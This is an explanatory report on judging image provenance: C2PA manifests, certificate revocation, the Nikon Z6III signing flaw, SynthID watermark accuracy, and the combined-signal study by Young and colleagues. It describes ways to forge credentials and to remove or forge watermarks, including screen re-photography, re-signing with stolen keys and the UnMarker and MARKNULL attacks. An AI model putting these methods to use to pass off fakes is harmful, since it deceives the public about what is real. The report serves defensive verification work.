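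Under C2PA, software should not display the contents of an invalid manifest by default. If it does, it must show a warning and must not attribute the contents to the signer. The same rule suits a model, which shouldn't write "according to the agency's record" when the agency's signature has failed validation.

A manifest can also pass validation even if the validator never confirmed that its certificate was still good. If the validator skips the revocation check or gets no answer from the issuer, C2PA treats this as information, not as a failure. The hash may also leave out parts of the file besides the manifest, and the validator reports this only as information too.

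### What a pass establishes

If every check succeeds, including the revocation and trust list checks, the signer's key signed these claims about these bytes, and neither the claims nor the bytes have changed since. This prevents some common kinds of cheating. For example, nobody can add smoke to an agency's signed photograph, or change its date, and still present the file under the agency's signature unless they have the agency's key or can get the agency's own system to sign the altered version.

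A record that passes validation does not prove that its claims are true or that the scene was real. Under C2PA's guiding principles, its specifications should not include judgments about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". The trust model covers only the signer's identity, so viewers must decide for themselves whether to believe what the signer wrote.

A valid record also does not show who took the picture. The signature on the claim identifies a product or the company behind it, so "signed by Nikon" means at most that a Nikon camera produced the record. A photographer or news agency can add its own signed statement. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes this as a signal independent of the product's signature.

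The signer of a file may also have had nothing to do with its origin. Young and colleagues warn that a valid manifest can contain arbitrary statements, which someone may have added later by signing the file again. If an unknown company signs an old picture today and writes that a camera took it this morning, the record will pass every check. A model should treat that statement like any other claim from a stranger.

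Time is easier to verify, but a time-stamp can prove only the latest time an image could have been made. A manifest can contain the camera's clock time, a signing time supplied by the signer, and a time-stamp from an independent authority. The independent time-stamp proves that the signed record existed by that moment. If the October 2023 footage of Ashdod had carried one, it would have refuted the claim that the footage showed a new strike on Tel Aviv. But a time-stamp from last night can't prove that a hospital burned last night, because someone could have signed a much older picture then.

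### Stolen keys, and the breaks of 2010 and 2011

C2PA's cryptography is only useful while the right people control the keys. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone removes the marks from an AI-generated picture and re-signs it with a certificate stolen from a device, adding a claim that a camera captured it. The picture would pass validation until somebody noticed the theft, reported it and updated the list of trusted signers.

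Camera makers had this problem long before C2PA existed. Canon sold a system for proving that photographs from its professional cameras had not been altered. In 2010 the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the secret keys from Canon cameras, and published doctored photographs that Canon's system accepted as original. On some models every camera shared a key, so a key taken from one camera was enough to forge pictures from any other camera of that model. In 2011 ElcomSoft also extracted the signing key from a Nikon camera, and Nikon's software accepted pictures that ElcomSoft had altered.

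C2PA's certificates improve on a shared signing key, mainly because an issuer can revoke them. A shared key is very hard to replace in cameras that people already own, and once it leaks, viewers can't distinguish old genuine signatures from new forgeries. Revocation lets a manufacturer withdraw its endorsement, but it doesn't show which of the pictures signed before then were fake.

### The Nikon Z6III

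In 2025 a Nikon camera signed false records without anyone stealing its key. Nikon released firmware with a signing service for the Z6III on 27 August, and about a week later the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. The flaw was in its multiple-exposure mode, which combines separate frames into one image. The mode accepted an unsigned frame from another camera, and the Z6III then signed the combined picture as its own. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the picture passed the online check offered by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes C2PA.

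Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), Nikon's notice did not identify the problem. Horshack then obtained a signature for a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated image, not a photograph of a screen, so it had none of the glare or visible pixels that might reveal a screen.

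Nikon then told its customers that it would revoke every certificate it had issued for the service. That was the right response, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why it was not enough. The available validation tools did not check for revocation by default, so they still accepted Horshack's pictures. The pictures failed when he turned the check on, and he asked the developers of c2patool, a free validator, to make it the default. heise online's *Photo news* noted that he also showed other verification sites were still accepting the falsified pictures.

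The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Nearly a year later, on 25 August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted that the signing service was still disabled.

None of the cryptography broke. The key stayed in the camera, the signature was genuine and the hash matched the file. But the record falsely implied that the picture had come through the camera's lens, which no validator can test from the file's signature. While the flaw was open, forging a Nikon credential took some patience and roughly the price of a Z6III, which is trivial for an intelligence service and not much for a determined hoaxer.

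The revocation also invalidated the credentials of honest photographers who had signed real pictures with the service. Nikon told them that these credentials could no longer serve as proof of provenance. A model that finds a revoked Nikon certificate should therefore treat the picture as it would an unsigned photograph. The revocation is not evidence that the picture is fake, because the flaw affected every Z6III with a certificate, however its owner used it.

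### A camera pointed at a screen

Even if the firmware were fixed, the simplest way to produce a misleading credential would still work. Someone can display an AI-generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its images. The camera will correctly record that it captured a photograph. Every assertion in the manifest may be true, including the time and place, but the viewer will still be deceived about the hospital. A signed photograph of a scene staged with actors and rubble can deceive viewers in the same way.

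Some cameras can record a depth map, which gives the distance to each part of the scene. C2PA has a standard assertion for depth maps, so a checker could look for a "street" that is as flat as a screen. This would make it harder to pass off a photo of a screen as a real scene, but the depth map comes from the same device as the photo, and anyone who can interfere with the camera's input may be able to supply a false one. Depth maps also don't help detect real scenes staged with actors.

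This attack is harder when the record includes a location. To obtain a signed photograph of a hospital in the right city, a forger might have to take the camera there or fool its positioning system. A detailed capture record therefore deserves more weight than a bare "captured by a camera", provided the device is secure. The forger has to get more details right, and other people can check those details against satellite images and weather reports.

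### Why a cloud signature and a camera signature deserve different weight

When a company generates a picture on its own servers and signs it there, it knows that its AI made the picture because it controls the whole process. Young and colleagues point out that cloud services protect their keys and programs with many layers of security and, most importantly, that the administrators want the service to work properly. They are confident that if Microsoft both generates and signs a file online, the assertions in the manifest are accurate.

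On a personal computer, the attacker may be the owner, who as administrator can modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using the key to sign a false statement.

Phones are somewhat better. Android and iOS can detect when an owner has removed the system's normal restrictions, and can report cryptographically whether the expected signing program is running unmodified. Cameras vary more, since an expensive model for news photographers may have a secure chip that is missing from a cheap one. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device can't provide high-confidence provenance, and that manufacturers will have to build in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of the hardware where the sensitive work happens.

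The people who most need offline signing are often photographing something important. A photographer in a city whose internet connection has been cut can't send each picture to a secure server for signing. A rule that discounted every offline signature would penalise the hospital photographer for wartime conditions. Young and colleagues want secure signing devices to be widely available, including where internet access is intermittent.

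The strongest signatures come from cloud services and mostly mark pictures as AI-generated, so people passing off a fake will remove them. They want a camera's signature instead, which comes from a device they can buy, take apart and point wherever they like. A cloud service's "AI-generated" record can therefore be close to conclusive about how the file was made, while a "captured by a camera" record needs more scrutiny. Even the cloud record can mislead if someone has run a real photograph through an AI tool to make it look synthetic, which is called a reversal attack.

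C2PA's Conformance Program, which began in 2025, is meant to make these differences visible. To get a product on the official list, a company signs a legal agreement and documents how the product creates and stores keys and prevents abuse. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes two assurance levels. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com, says Level 2 requires stricter security controls than Level 1. The level appears inside the signing certificate, so a validator can read it from the file.

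A product has a maximum level, but an individual copy may have a certificate for a lower one. A model should therefore use the level in the file's own certificate, not the highest level advertised for that phone or camera.

The levels measure how confident one can be that a product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. That is useful but narrow, since a Level 2 phone photographing a screen is behaving exactly as intended. Strong key storage would not have fixed the Z6III either, because the camera's own software misused the key. The levels also only rank products, whereas a likelihood ratio needs the share of fakes that carry a given kind of credential. Nobody seems to have published that share for either level, and C2PA's list of threats to its technology explicitly leaves out how likely they are.

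For now, a model can reasonably give a Level 2 signature more weight than a Level 1 signature from a similar device, but it has no basis for deciding how much more. Platforms face the same difficulty. Young and colleagues note that C2PA has not decided how websites should display the levels, and they expect confusion if some sites show low-security manifests and others hide them.

### The critics and the replies

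Neal Krawetz, a forensic analyst who runs the image-analysis site FotoForensics, has argued for years that C2PA relies on trust where people need evidence. A viewer has to trust that the metadata was accurate at signing, that the signer is honest, that the authority gave the certificate to the right party and that the checking tool works. He thinks a signature can make false metadata more dangerous by making it look official. The Z6III illustrates this problem, since an AI-generated image of a pug received the same approval as a news photograph.

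The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, has focused more on privacy and identity. If viewers start to expect signed records, people with good reasons to withhold their identity or location will face pressure to reveal them.

C2PA's supporters concede much of this. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, published *Content Credentials* (2025) with its counterparts in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The guidance states that the metadata alone can't tell a viewer whether content is "true", and compares the metadata to a nutrition label. It adds that the technology works only if viewers trust that the information is accurate, which is essentially Krawetz's point.

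The four agencies also say that a missing record should not automatically make a picture less trustworthy. But they expect that widespread use of signed records may lead the public to suspect unsigned media anyway. This is a real drawback, and C2PA can't remove it by urging people to judge unsigned media fairly.

The standard partly protects privacy. Signing is generally voluntary, and creators can choose how much to include. Someone who later edits a file can also remove an assertion, such as one containing a location, as long as the new manifest declares the removal, but they may not remove the list of actions or the hard binding. Removing assertions protects a source whose editor is careful, but is less help to someone who has already posted the original.

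The supporters' best argument is that a digital signature can protect a real picture from a claim that it is fake. Young and colleagues maintain that only a signature on the original can do this reliably, because a liar can point to the errors any detector makes. The agencies make a related argument about public figures. If a minister's office always signs its videos, a forger will find it harder to pass off an unsigned one as official.

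The critics are right that a signature requires people to judge the signer instead of the picture, but this can still help. An editor who has worked with an agency for twenty years knows a good deal about its honesty and almost nothing about a random file. The critics' objection is much stronger when the signer has no history, and C2PA's term "valid" makes this difference easy to forget.

### What to read besides "valid"

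A model that receives a manifest should first check which company or product signed it, whether the certificate leads to C2PA's trust list or another list, and whether a photographer or publisher has added a separate signature. The certificate also gives the security level. The model should make sure that the validation result came from a tool it called itself. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls a device can change the result on its way from the validator, and a user's screenshot of a green tick is even weaker evidence.

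The source type shows whether the signer is claiming a camera capture, an AI-generated picture or a mixture. It matters whether the signer made that claim or the software gathered it from elsewhere. If the manifest lists a camera capture but an invisible watermark in the same file points to an AI generator, the model shouldn't trust the manifest just because it is signed.

The edit history should lead back to a capture, with no ingredient of unknown provenance along the way. It may also be incomplete, because version 2.3 recommends that signers declare whether they have included all actions but doesn't require it. A short list of edits therefore doesn't prove there were no others. Young and colleagues want validators to show where in the picture each edit occurred, with thumbnails of earlier versions where possible. This would have helped with the photograph of the Kuwaiti pilot, whose rescue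 was real although someone had sharpened the image with AI. A model could have seen whether the tool changed the whole image slightly or replaced the man's hand.

A revocation check is reassuring only if the validator checked with the issuer and the issuer confirmed that the certificate had not been revoked. If the result is "skipped", "inaccessible" or "unknown", the certificate may have been revoked. These results matter most for a product with a recent security problem.

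Two versions of the hospital photograph could both come back as "valid". One has a Level 2 certificate from a phone, a capture record with last night's time and the right location, a single declared crop, an independent time-stamp and a confirmed revocation check. The other has a signature from an editing program, an ingredient of unknown provenance and no revocation check. The first is good evidence that a camera took the picture, and fairly good evidence of when and where. The second should barely change the model's view of the hospital.

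## Laboratory tests of invisible watermarks

A screenshot of the better-documented hospital photograph would have no manifest, so the model would have to judge it as an unsigned picture. An invisible watermark might survive the screenshot. How much weight the model should give a decoder's result depends on how often decoders make mistakes and how easily people can remove or fake the watermark.

### Two ways to hide a mark

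One design adds the mark to a finished picture. Engineers train two neural networks together: an encoder, which makes tiny changes to the picture, and a decoder, which scores how likely it is that those changes are present. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google DeepMind built its system this way. During training, software distorts both marked and unmarked pictures at random, for example by cropping or compressing them, before the decoder sees them. It then adjusts the two networks to make this sum as small as possible on average:

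penalty for missing the mark on a distorted marked picture + penalty for finding a mark on a distorted unmarked picture

The encoder must also keep the visible difference between the original and the marked picture below a fixed limit. That limit forces a compromise, because a stronger mark is easier to read but also easier to see. Storing more bits also makes the mark easier to see.

The other design adds the mark before the picture is generated. A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. The company can choose starting noise that contains a secret pattern. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such schemes. Tree-Ring puts circular patterns into the frequencies of the noise. Gaussian Shading encrypts a string of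 bits and uses it to pick noise with the same statistical distribution as ordinary noise, so marked pictures look like any others from that generator. The decoder reads either mark by running the generator backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise, then checking it for the pattern.

A starting-noise mark doesn't have to reduce picture quality, but Google chose an encoder, mainly because it wanted a single mark that would work with all its current and future generators. A starting-noise mark is tied to a particular generator, and checking for it can be slow because each check runs that generator backwards. Gowal and colleagues expect checks to outnumber markings by orders of magnitude, since social networks and search engines may one day check most of what they carry.

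The choice also affects what a mark shows about a picture's origin. A starting-noise mark normally shows that the generator produced the picture, whereas an encoder will mark any picture it receives, including a photograph. In Google's robustness test, its encoder successfully marked 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard research collection of mostly ordinary photographs.

### From recovered bits to a decision

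Many watermarks contain a message encoded as a string of bits. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), explains that the message might identify a model or a user, and that the system usually adds redundant bits so that it can recover the message despite errors. The decoder reads a string from the picture and compares it with the expected one. Compression and cropping flip some bits, so the system accepts a match that is close enough.

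Suppose the string has 256 bits and the system requires 75% of them, or 192, to be correct. If each bit from an unmarked picture is a fair coin flip, about 128 will match by chance, with a standard deviation of 8, so 192 is eight standard deviations above the average. The probability of 192 or more matches is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. At that rate, the chance of getting any false matches in 180 billion unmarked pictures is less than 1 in 20,000. If the system compared each picture with the strings of a million users, the probability of a false match would still be only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per picture.

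Under these assumptions, chance errors are negligible, and the weight of a detection depends on whether someone forged the mark and on what the encoder marked.

Gowal and colleagues warn, however, that the bits usually can't be modelled as fair coin flips. If the 256 bits came in 32 groups of eight, and all the bits in a group always matched or failed together, an unmarked picture would pass whenever at least 24 of the groups matched by luck, which happens about once in 286 pictures. Real decoders are unlikely to be that bad, but the example shows why a tiny false-positive rate calculated from a formula needs checking against real pictures. Van Houten and colleagues had the same problem with camera noise.

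Google's engineers avoid the formula by running the decoder on pictures known to be unmarked and counting how many score at least as high as the picture in question. If none of 9,999 does, the strongest claim they can support is that an unmarked picture would score this high at most about once in 10,000 times. They would need about four quadrillion pictures to support a figure of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ this way.

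They can run the same test in the other direction, using pictures known to be marked, and let the system abstain when the evidence is unclear. The public version of Google's detector reports only whether it detected a watermark, so "not detected" covers every file without a confident signal, including those with unclear evidence.

### What Google built and measured

SynthID-Image has to satisfy conflicting requirements. The mark must be invisible even on difficult pictures, such as logos and gradual colour gradients. The decoder must detect it after everyday editing, with a very low false positive rate. Marking should add no more than a few per cent to generation time. The system also has to resist attempts to remove or fake the mark, and still read old marks after Google introduces a new version.

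By October 2025, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames. A year later, the company reported a total of over 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

Gowal and colleagues published measurements for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies. It stores 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. The researchers applied 30 common distortions, including rotation, noise, colour filters, overlaid text and compression, first at random strengths and then at the most severe setting. They set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the severe distortions. The closest competitor was WAM, Meta's openly released watermark.

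| Distortion | SynthID-O detected | WAM detected |
|---|---|---|
| All types, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All types, most severe | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Rotation, cropping and similar changes, most severe | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several distortions combined, most severe | 98.06% | 55.96% |

SynthID-O also added the fewest visible flaws in a study that collected 10,000 human ratings for each method. This matters because a method can gain robustness by making its mark more visible. StegaStamp, an older research system, withstood noise and compression very well but damaged the pictures most.

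These are excellent results, though Google was testing its own product. Its engineers chose the wide range of distortions they train their encoder and decoder against, and the test probably resembles that training more than it resembles the training of the other methods. The results are also for the partner variant, which may not behave exactly like the one behind Google's public website.

If the public system did equally well, a detection would have a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 (0.9998 divided by 0.001) in favour of the hypothesis that a SynthID encoder had marked the picture. The 0.1% false positive rate was chosen for a benchmark, and the real rate could be lower. Google says in its FAQ that the detector can flag unmarked content in very rare cases, but it gives no rate. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that people make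 a million verification requests a day. If half of those files were unmarked and the false positive rate were 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 500 files a day.

One case from 2026 suggests that invisible watermarks are also durable outside the laboratory. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax image of the American senator Mitch McConnell, which spread while people were speculating about his health. The watermark was still readable after users had taken screenshots of the image and shared it across several platforms.

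### The threat model and the open detector

Watermarks withstand ordinary distortions more easily than deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues list several goals an attacker might have: removing a mark, forging one, copying the watermarking networks, extracting a secret key or changing the hidden message. How hard each one is depends on what the attacker has. An attacker who can only submit pictures and see the results has far less to work with than one who has the decoder itself, or the same picture with and without its mark.

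Gowal and colleagues at Google say perfect security is impossible, and they aim to make large-scale attacks by outsiders too expensive. Their published results measure detection after ordinary distortions but don't include success rates for deliberate attacks.

Access to the detector affects security as well as convenience. If anyone could query it without limit, an attacker could check whether each attempt had worked and use the answers to build a substitute detector. For this reason, Google at first limited its dedicated detector site to selected journalists, researchers and other testers, although ordinary users could already check files through the Gemini app.

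Google opened the site to everyone in October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The site reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026) adds in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that it will also read Apple's. Users have to sign in and can check only a limited number of files a day. Google's terms forbid using software to check files in bulk, and the site keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours.

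These limits slow repeated probing, though someone with many accounts could get around them. They also stop developers from connecting a model to the site to check every picture. A model's makers have to arrange another route, such as the check inside Gemini or OpenAI's interface, which also reads SynthID.

### Removal

The strongest removal results come from attacks that had no access to the detector, so the limits on Google's website would not have prevented them. University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that a tool called UnMarker defeated watermarks more than 50% of the time on several systems, including SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature, without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermark's design. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reports that an attack without detector access succeeded 100% of the time against SynthID-Image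 and cut the share of correctly recovered bits to an average of 53.14% across nine other watermarking schemes.

That last figure is close to what an unmarked picture would give. In the 256-bit example, it means 136 correct bits, compared with the 128 expected by chance and the 192 the system requires. A typical decoder would not detect the watermark.

The Waterloo researchers say their tool, UnMarker, can remove any AI image watermark. The MARKNULL team disagrees, and describes UnMarker as ineffective against marks in the starting noise. UnMarker's success rate of a little above one half also leaves many marks in place. The MARKNULL result is harder to dismiss because it covers both watermark designs and, according to the team, leaves the pictures looking almost unchanged. The team also explored a detector for pictures altered by its attack, which may eventually make it possible to tell that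 a watermark was removed. No public checking tool appears to include such a detector yet.

A third, disputed claim came in April 2026, when a software developer using the name Aloshdenny announced that he had reverse-engineered SynthID and could strip its marks from pictures or insert them into others. In *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, an article for The Verge, Weatherbed (2026) quotes Google's reply: "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." Weatherbed had not tested the tool, but doubted that it would let an unskilled person add or remove marks. Aloshdenny admitted that he could not delete the mark completely and had only confused the decoder.

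A model gets the same result, "not detected", whether the watermark is gone or the decoder failed to read it, so the difference hardly matters at first. It may matter later. Google can't change the marks on pictures already in circulation, but it can update the decoder, and an improved decoder might recover a mark that is still partly there. Old negative results are therefore worth rechecking.

Even a perfect removal tool affects only the pictures people run through it. Aloshdenny thinks SynthID is meant to "raise the cost of misuse high enough that most people don't bother". The McConnell hoaxer evidently didn't bother to remove the watermark, but an intelligence service would.

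Even a little deliberate removal weakens a "not detected" result far more than all the ordinary distortions in Google's test. Suppose it were certain that a picture, if fake, came from a tool that adds SynthID. With only ordinary distortions, the decoder would miss 0.02% of such fakes, and "not detected" would multiply the odds that the picture was real by about 5,000. If 10% of the people making these fakes removed the mark, the same result would multiply the odds by only 10. Raising the decoder's detection rate from 99.98% to 100% would then make no noticeable difference.

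### Forgery

Removing watermarks from AI-generated pictures doesn't weaken a detected watermark as evidence that a picture is AI-generated, as long as real pictures don't acquire watermarks. Forged watermarks weaken that evidence directly. They also make reversal attacks possible and can get a company blamed for a picture it never produced.

Forgers have clearly succeeded against marks in the starting noise. Lee and colleagues cite Müller and colleagues (2025), who forged such marks using a picture the target company had watermarked, without access to the internals of the company's generator. It is still unclear how good such forgeries can get.

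Lee and colleagues approach this with rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that relates how much information someone has about a signal to how accurately they can reconstruct it. A forger who lacks the company's generator must rely on a substitute, and the two will interpret the same picture slightly differently. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the noise follows a bell curve, Lee and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error in the forger's version of the starting noise:

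smallest possible error ≥ D + σ² × 2^(−2(R − I))

Here R is the amount of information the forger has, σ² is the variance of the noise, and D measures the mismatch between the two generators. I is the information lost because of that mismatch, equal to ½ log₂(1 + D/σ²). As the forger gains information, the second term shrinks towards zero, but D remains regardless of computing power.

In an invented example, the variance is 1 and the mismatch is 0.1. With 2 bits of information for each noise value, a forger with the right generator could reduce the error to about 0.06, while a forger with the substitute generator could not get below about 0.17. Even with unlimited information, the second forger would still have an error of 0.1.

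This limit applies only to perfect forgery. An imperfect forgery can still pass, because a decoder that tolerates damage from compression also tolerates damage from a poor forgery. Some schemes store their bits in the signs of the noise values. If a random error of 0.17 were added to these values, about 88% of the signs would still be correct. That is well above the 75% in the earlier example, so the forgery would pass.

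The leftover error is useful in practice because it follows a recognisable pattern. Lee and colleagues find that a substitute generator shifts the recovered noise in a consistent direction and distorts its local structure, so a company can look for those deviations before it reads the watermark. They report that the check works against a range of forgeries and still tolerates common distortions. However, only the company can run it, because it requires the original generator. The bound also offers no protection if the forger has that generator, because the mismatch then disappears. This is a serious limitation for any company that publishes its models.

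None of this analysis applies directly to SynthID, whose mark comes from an encoder. Google defends against forgery by making each mark depend on the picture, so a mark copied from one picture shouldn't work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest keeping fingerprints of generated pictures and accepting a watermark only if the picture matches one of them. This would catch many forgeries but require a very large database. Apart from Aloshdenny's disputed claim, the published attacks on SynthID described here aim to remove the mark. On present evidence, a model should treat missed SynthID marks as a much greater risk than forged ones, although it should be more cautious with a photograph that an army badly wants to discredit.

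### What the mark covers

Google warns on the detector's front page, "This is not a general AI detector." It finds marks only from companies that use SynthID, and Google is far from the only source of AI pictures, as Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) points out. Anyone can download an open image model and run it on their own computer, where no company can make them keep a watermarking step. A model can therefore learn something about a picture from one company's mark, but it learns nothing about an unmarked picture next to it.

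The table gives invented figures for a model that starts with an estimate of 50% and then gets a "not detected" result. They are based on a decoder that misses 0.02% of intact marks and wrongly flags 0.1% of real pictures.

| Where the fakes come from | Fakes with no readable mark | Belief that the picture is real |
|---|---|---|
| All from SynthID tools, and nobody removes the mark | 0.02% | 99.98% |
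| All from SynthID tools, and 10% of makers remove it | 10% | 91% |
| 40% from SynthID tools, and nobody removes it | 60% | 62% |
| 40% from SynthID tools, and half of those makers remove it | 80% | 56% |

The last two rows are closer to the position of a model looking at the hospital photograph, except that the model doesn't know the 40%. Nobody publishes the share of deceptive pictures that come from participating tools, and people who make such pictures can switch to another tool. As Apple and others join, a negative reading will become more informative about casual fakes, but it will remain nearly worthless against somebody who deliberately chose an unmarked generator.

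Coverage is incomplete even within Google's own products. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) says that Google Photos adds the watermark when someone uses generative AI to change part of a photograph, but that some edits, such as recolouring a small flower in the background, may be too small for SynthID to mark. An edit that small could change the meaning of a news photograph, for example by recolouring an armband so that a soldier appears to belong to a different army.

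The same feature means that a marked picture may be a real photograph. The picture of the American pilot in Kuwait had a genuine watermark, but the rescue really happened. Google's detector shows which segments of a video or audio file contain a mark, but for a still image it reports only whether there is one.

Watermarks that AI editors add to real photographs probably weaken a detection as evidence of fakery far more than chance errors do. Suppose 40% of fakes have a readable mark, and 1% of real photographs have one because their owners used an AI editor. If another 0.1% of real photographs trigger false alarms, a detection has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.011, or about 36, in favour of "fake". Eliminating every false alarm would raise the ratio only to 40. If AI touch-ups put marks on 5% of real photographs, the ratio would fall to about 8, even if nobody forged a mark.

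## Tests of several signals together, and of signals that contradict each other

Engineers recommend using watermarks and manifests together, sometimes with a fingerprint as a third layer, because watermarks survive more handling but hold less detail. Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a guide to the AI Act's transparency rules, generally agree to put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on the images and video their AI produces. Models will therefore receive more files with two signals, and some of those signals will conflict.

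### Sixty combinations

Young and colleagues at Microsoft worked out what a checker could learn from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed nearly ideal conditions, in which a company generates a picture on secure servers, signs it there, watermarks it and stores its fingerprint. The watermark and the fingerprint each lead to a copy of the manifest in the company's database, so a checker can still find the manifest if the file no longer contains it.

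The attached manifest can match the file, fail to match it or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks have five possible results each, including a failed connection. Multiplying these gives 75 combinations, of which the study lists 60 that attacks and errors could produce:

| What the checker finds | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file | 16 | High |
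| The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file | 4 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash doesn't match | 10 | Low |
| Only the fingerprint matches an entry in the database | 18 | Lowest |
| No signal leads to a record | 12 | None |

High confidence means that the file is exactly the one the company signed, and that nobody has changed the company's claims about it. Only 20 of the 60 combinations reach that level, which The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* calls sobering. The figure doesn't measure how often real files would reach it, because Young and colleagues analysed the combinations on paper and some are far more common than others. The researchers expect most files to end up in the last group until more companies adopt C2PA.

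The second route to high confidence is useful when a platform has removed the manifest but left the image data unchanged, or when someone has swapped the manifest for one that doesn't fit, because the watermark still leads to the original record. But like the first route, it needs an exact hash match, and a screenshot changes the data. Suppose the hospital photographer's phone had added such a watermark. A model with only a screenshot could use it to find the original record and learn when and where the phone took the picture. The model would then have to make its own comparison of the screenshot and the original, because the hash would no longer match.

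A watermark alone does not justify high confidence, because it survives editing and can still be read after someone has changed a detail that matters. If a forger manages to copy a mark onto another picture, the decoder will read a genuine identifier that belongs to a different file. The hash comparison detects both the edit and the copied mark.

Young and colleagues leave fingerprint matches to forensic specialists, because someone has to compare the two pictures by eye. A small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint, and attackers can alter a picture so that its fingerprint matches an unrelated picture's.

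The study seems too strict about one kind of fingerprint match. If the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash exactly matches the file, the study still gives the result the lowest confidence until a person reviews it. An exact hash match should be just as convincing however the checker found the manifest.

In another respect, the study's grading is too lenient, because the checker ignores the other two signals once the attached manifest passes. One of the 16 high-confidence combinations has a valid manifest, no detectable watermark, and a fingerprint that leads to the record of a different version. An honest edit could produce this result, but so could someone who removed the watermark from an AI-generated picture and signed it as a photograph. The grade "high" alone would give a model no reason to investigate.

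### Three attacks that reverse the signals

Young and colleagues illustrate the danger with three scenarios, which they did not test on viewers or models. Each scenario shows what information a model would need to avoid a mistake.

In the first case, someone makes a trivial change to a real photograph with an AI tool. The tool correctly records that AI modified part of the image and adds its watermark. A checker that reads only the watermark then reports the photograph as AI-generated or modified, and people dismiss it. Every signal in the file is accurate, so better cryptography would not help.

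The model needs a thumbnail of the original and a record of which region the tool changed. It could then tell the user that AI had erased a cable from the sky above the hospital, and that the rubble and the ambulances were in the original photograph. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how to record such a region, for example as a rectangle in a photograph or as the seconds of a video in which AI replaced a speaker's face. But programs may leave the region out because some editing tools can't define one, so a missing region doesn't mean that AI changed the whole picture.

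A model also has to read the recorded steps in order. In one of C2PA's examples, the source-type code for wholly AI-generated media appears on a step that enhances an existing file. A model that only searched the manifest for the code would wrongly conclude that AI had generated the scene. The first step is a better guide to the picture's origin. If it is "created" and carries the code, the picture began as AI output, whereas "opened" means that the program started from an existing file.

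The second scenario is the re-signing attack with a stolen device certificate, which presents a synthetic picture as a camera capture. Against this attack, a model needs the signer's security level and an up-to-date list of trusted signers. Neither is a complete defence. The list won't help if nobody has noticed the theft yet, and a low security level is a reason for caution but isn't evidence that the picture is fake. Young and colleagues also suggest shared databases of manifests, where a checker could look for an earlier record of the same picture and might find that an AI company had signed it first.

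In the third scenario, a real photograph has only unsigned metadata, and someone changes the date to make an old disaster look current or a current event look old. Microsoft's preferred checker ignores unsigned fields, so it displays no date. This avoids the error but leaves the date of the event unknown. A model needs to distinguish signed fields from unsigned ones, and a signed capture time or an older copy of the picture would help settle the date.

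The Exif date field may be unprotected even in a file with a valid manifest. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* points out that C2PA's integrity check does not apply to an "exclusion range" of the file, and recommends that any such system protect other metadata too. A model should take the date from the signed record instead of the Exif field.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley who was not involved in the study, thinks deceiving the public would be "significantly harder" if the whole industry adopted Microsoft's approach, though states and other sophisticated attackers could still get around it. According to The Decoder, Microsoft has made no binding commitment to follow the study's recommendations.

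### An AI picture with a valid human record

Checking both layers matters most when they contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such contradictions in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, and marked them with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that stores 256 bits. They counted a mark as present if the decoder recovered at least 75% of the bits.

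The researchers then signed the watermarked images with two different manifests. The accurate manifest recorded that AI had created the picture, while the misleading one recorded only an edit in a photo editor and gave no source type. Both signatures were intact, and signing didn't change the pixels, so the watermark was equally readable in both versions.

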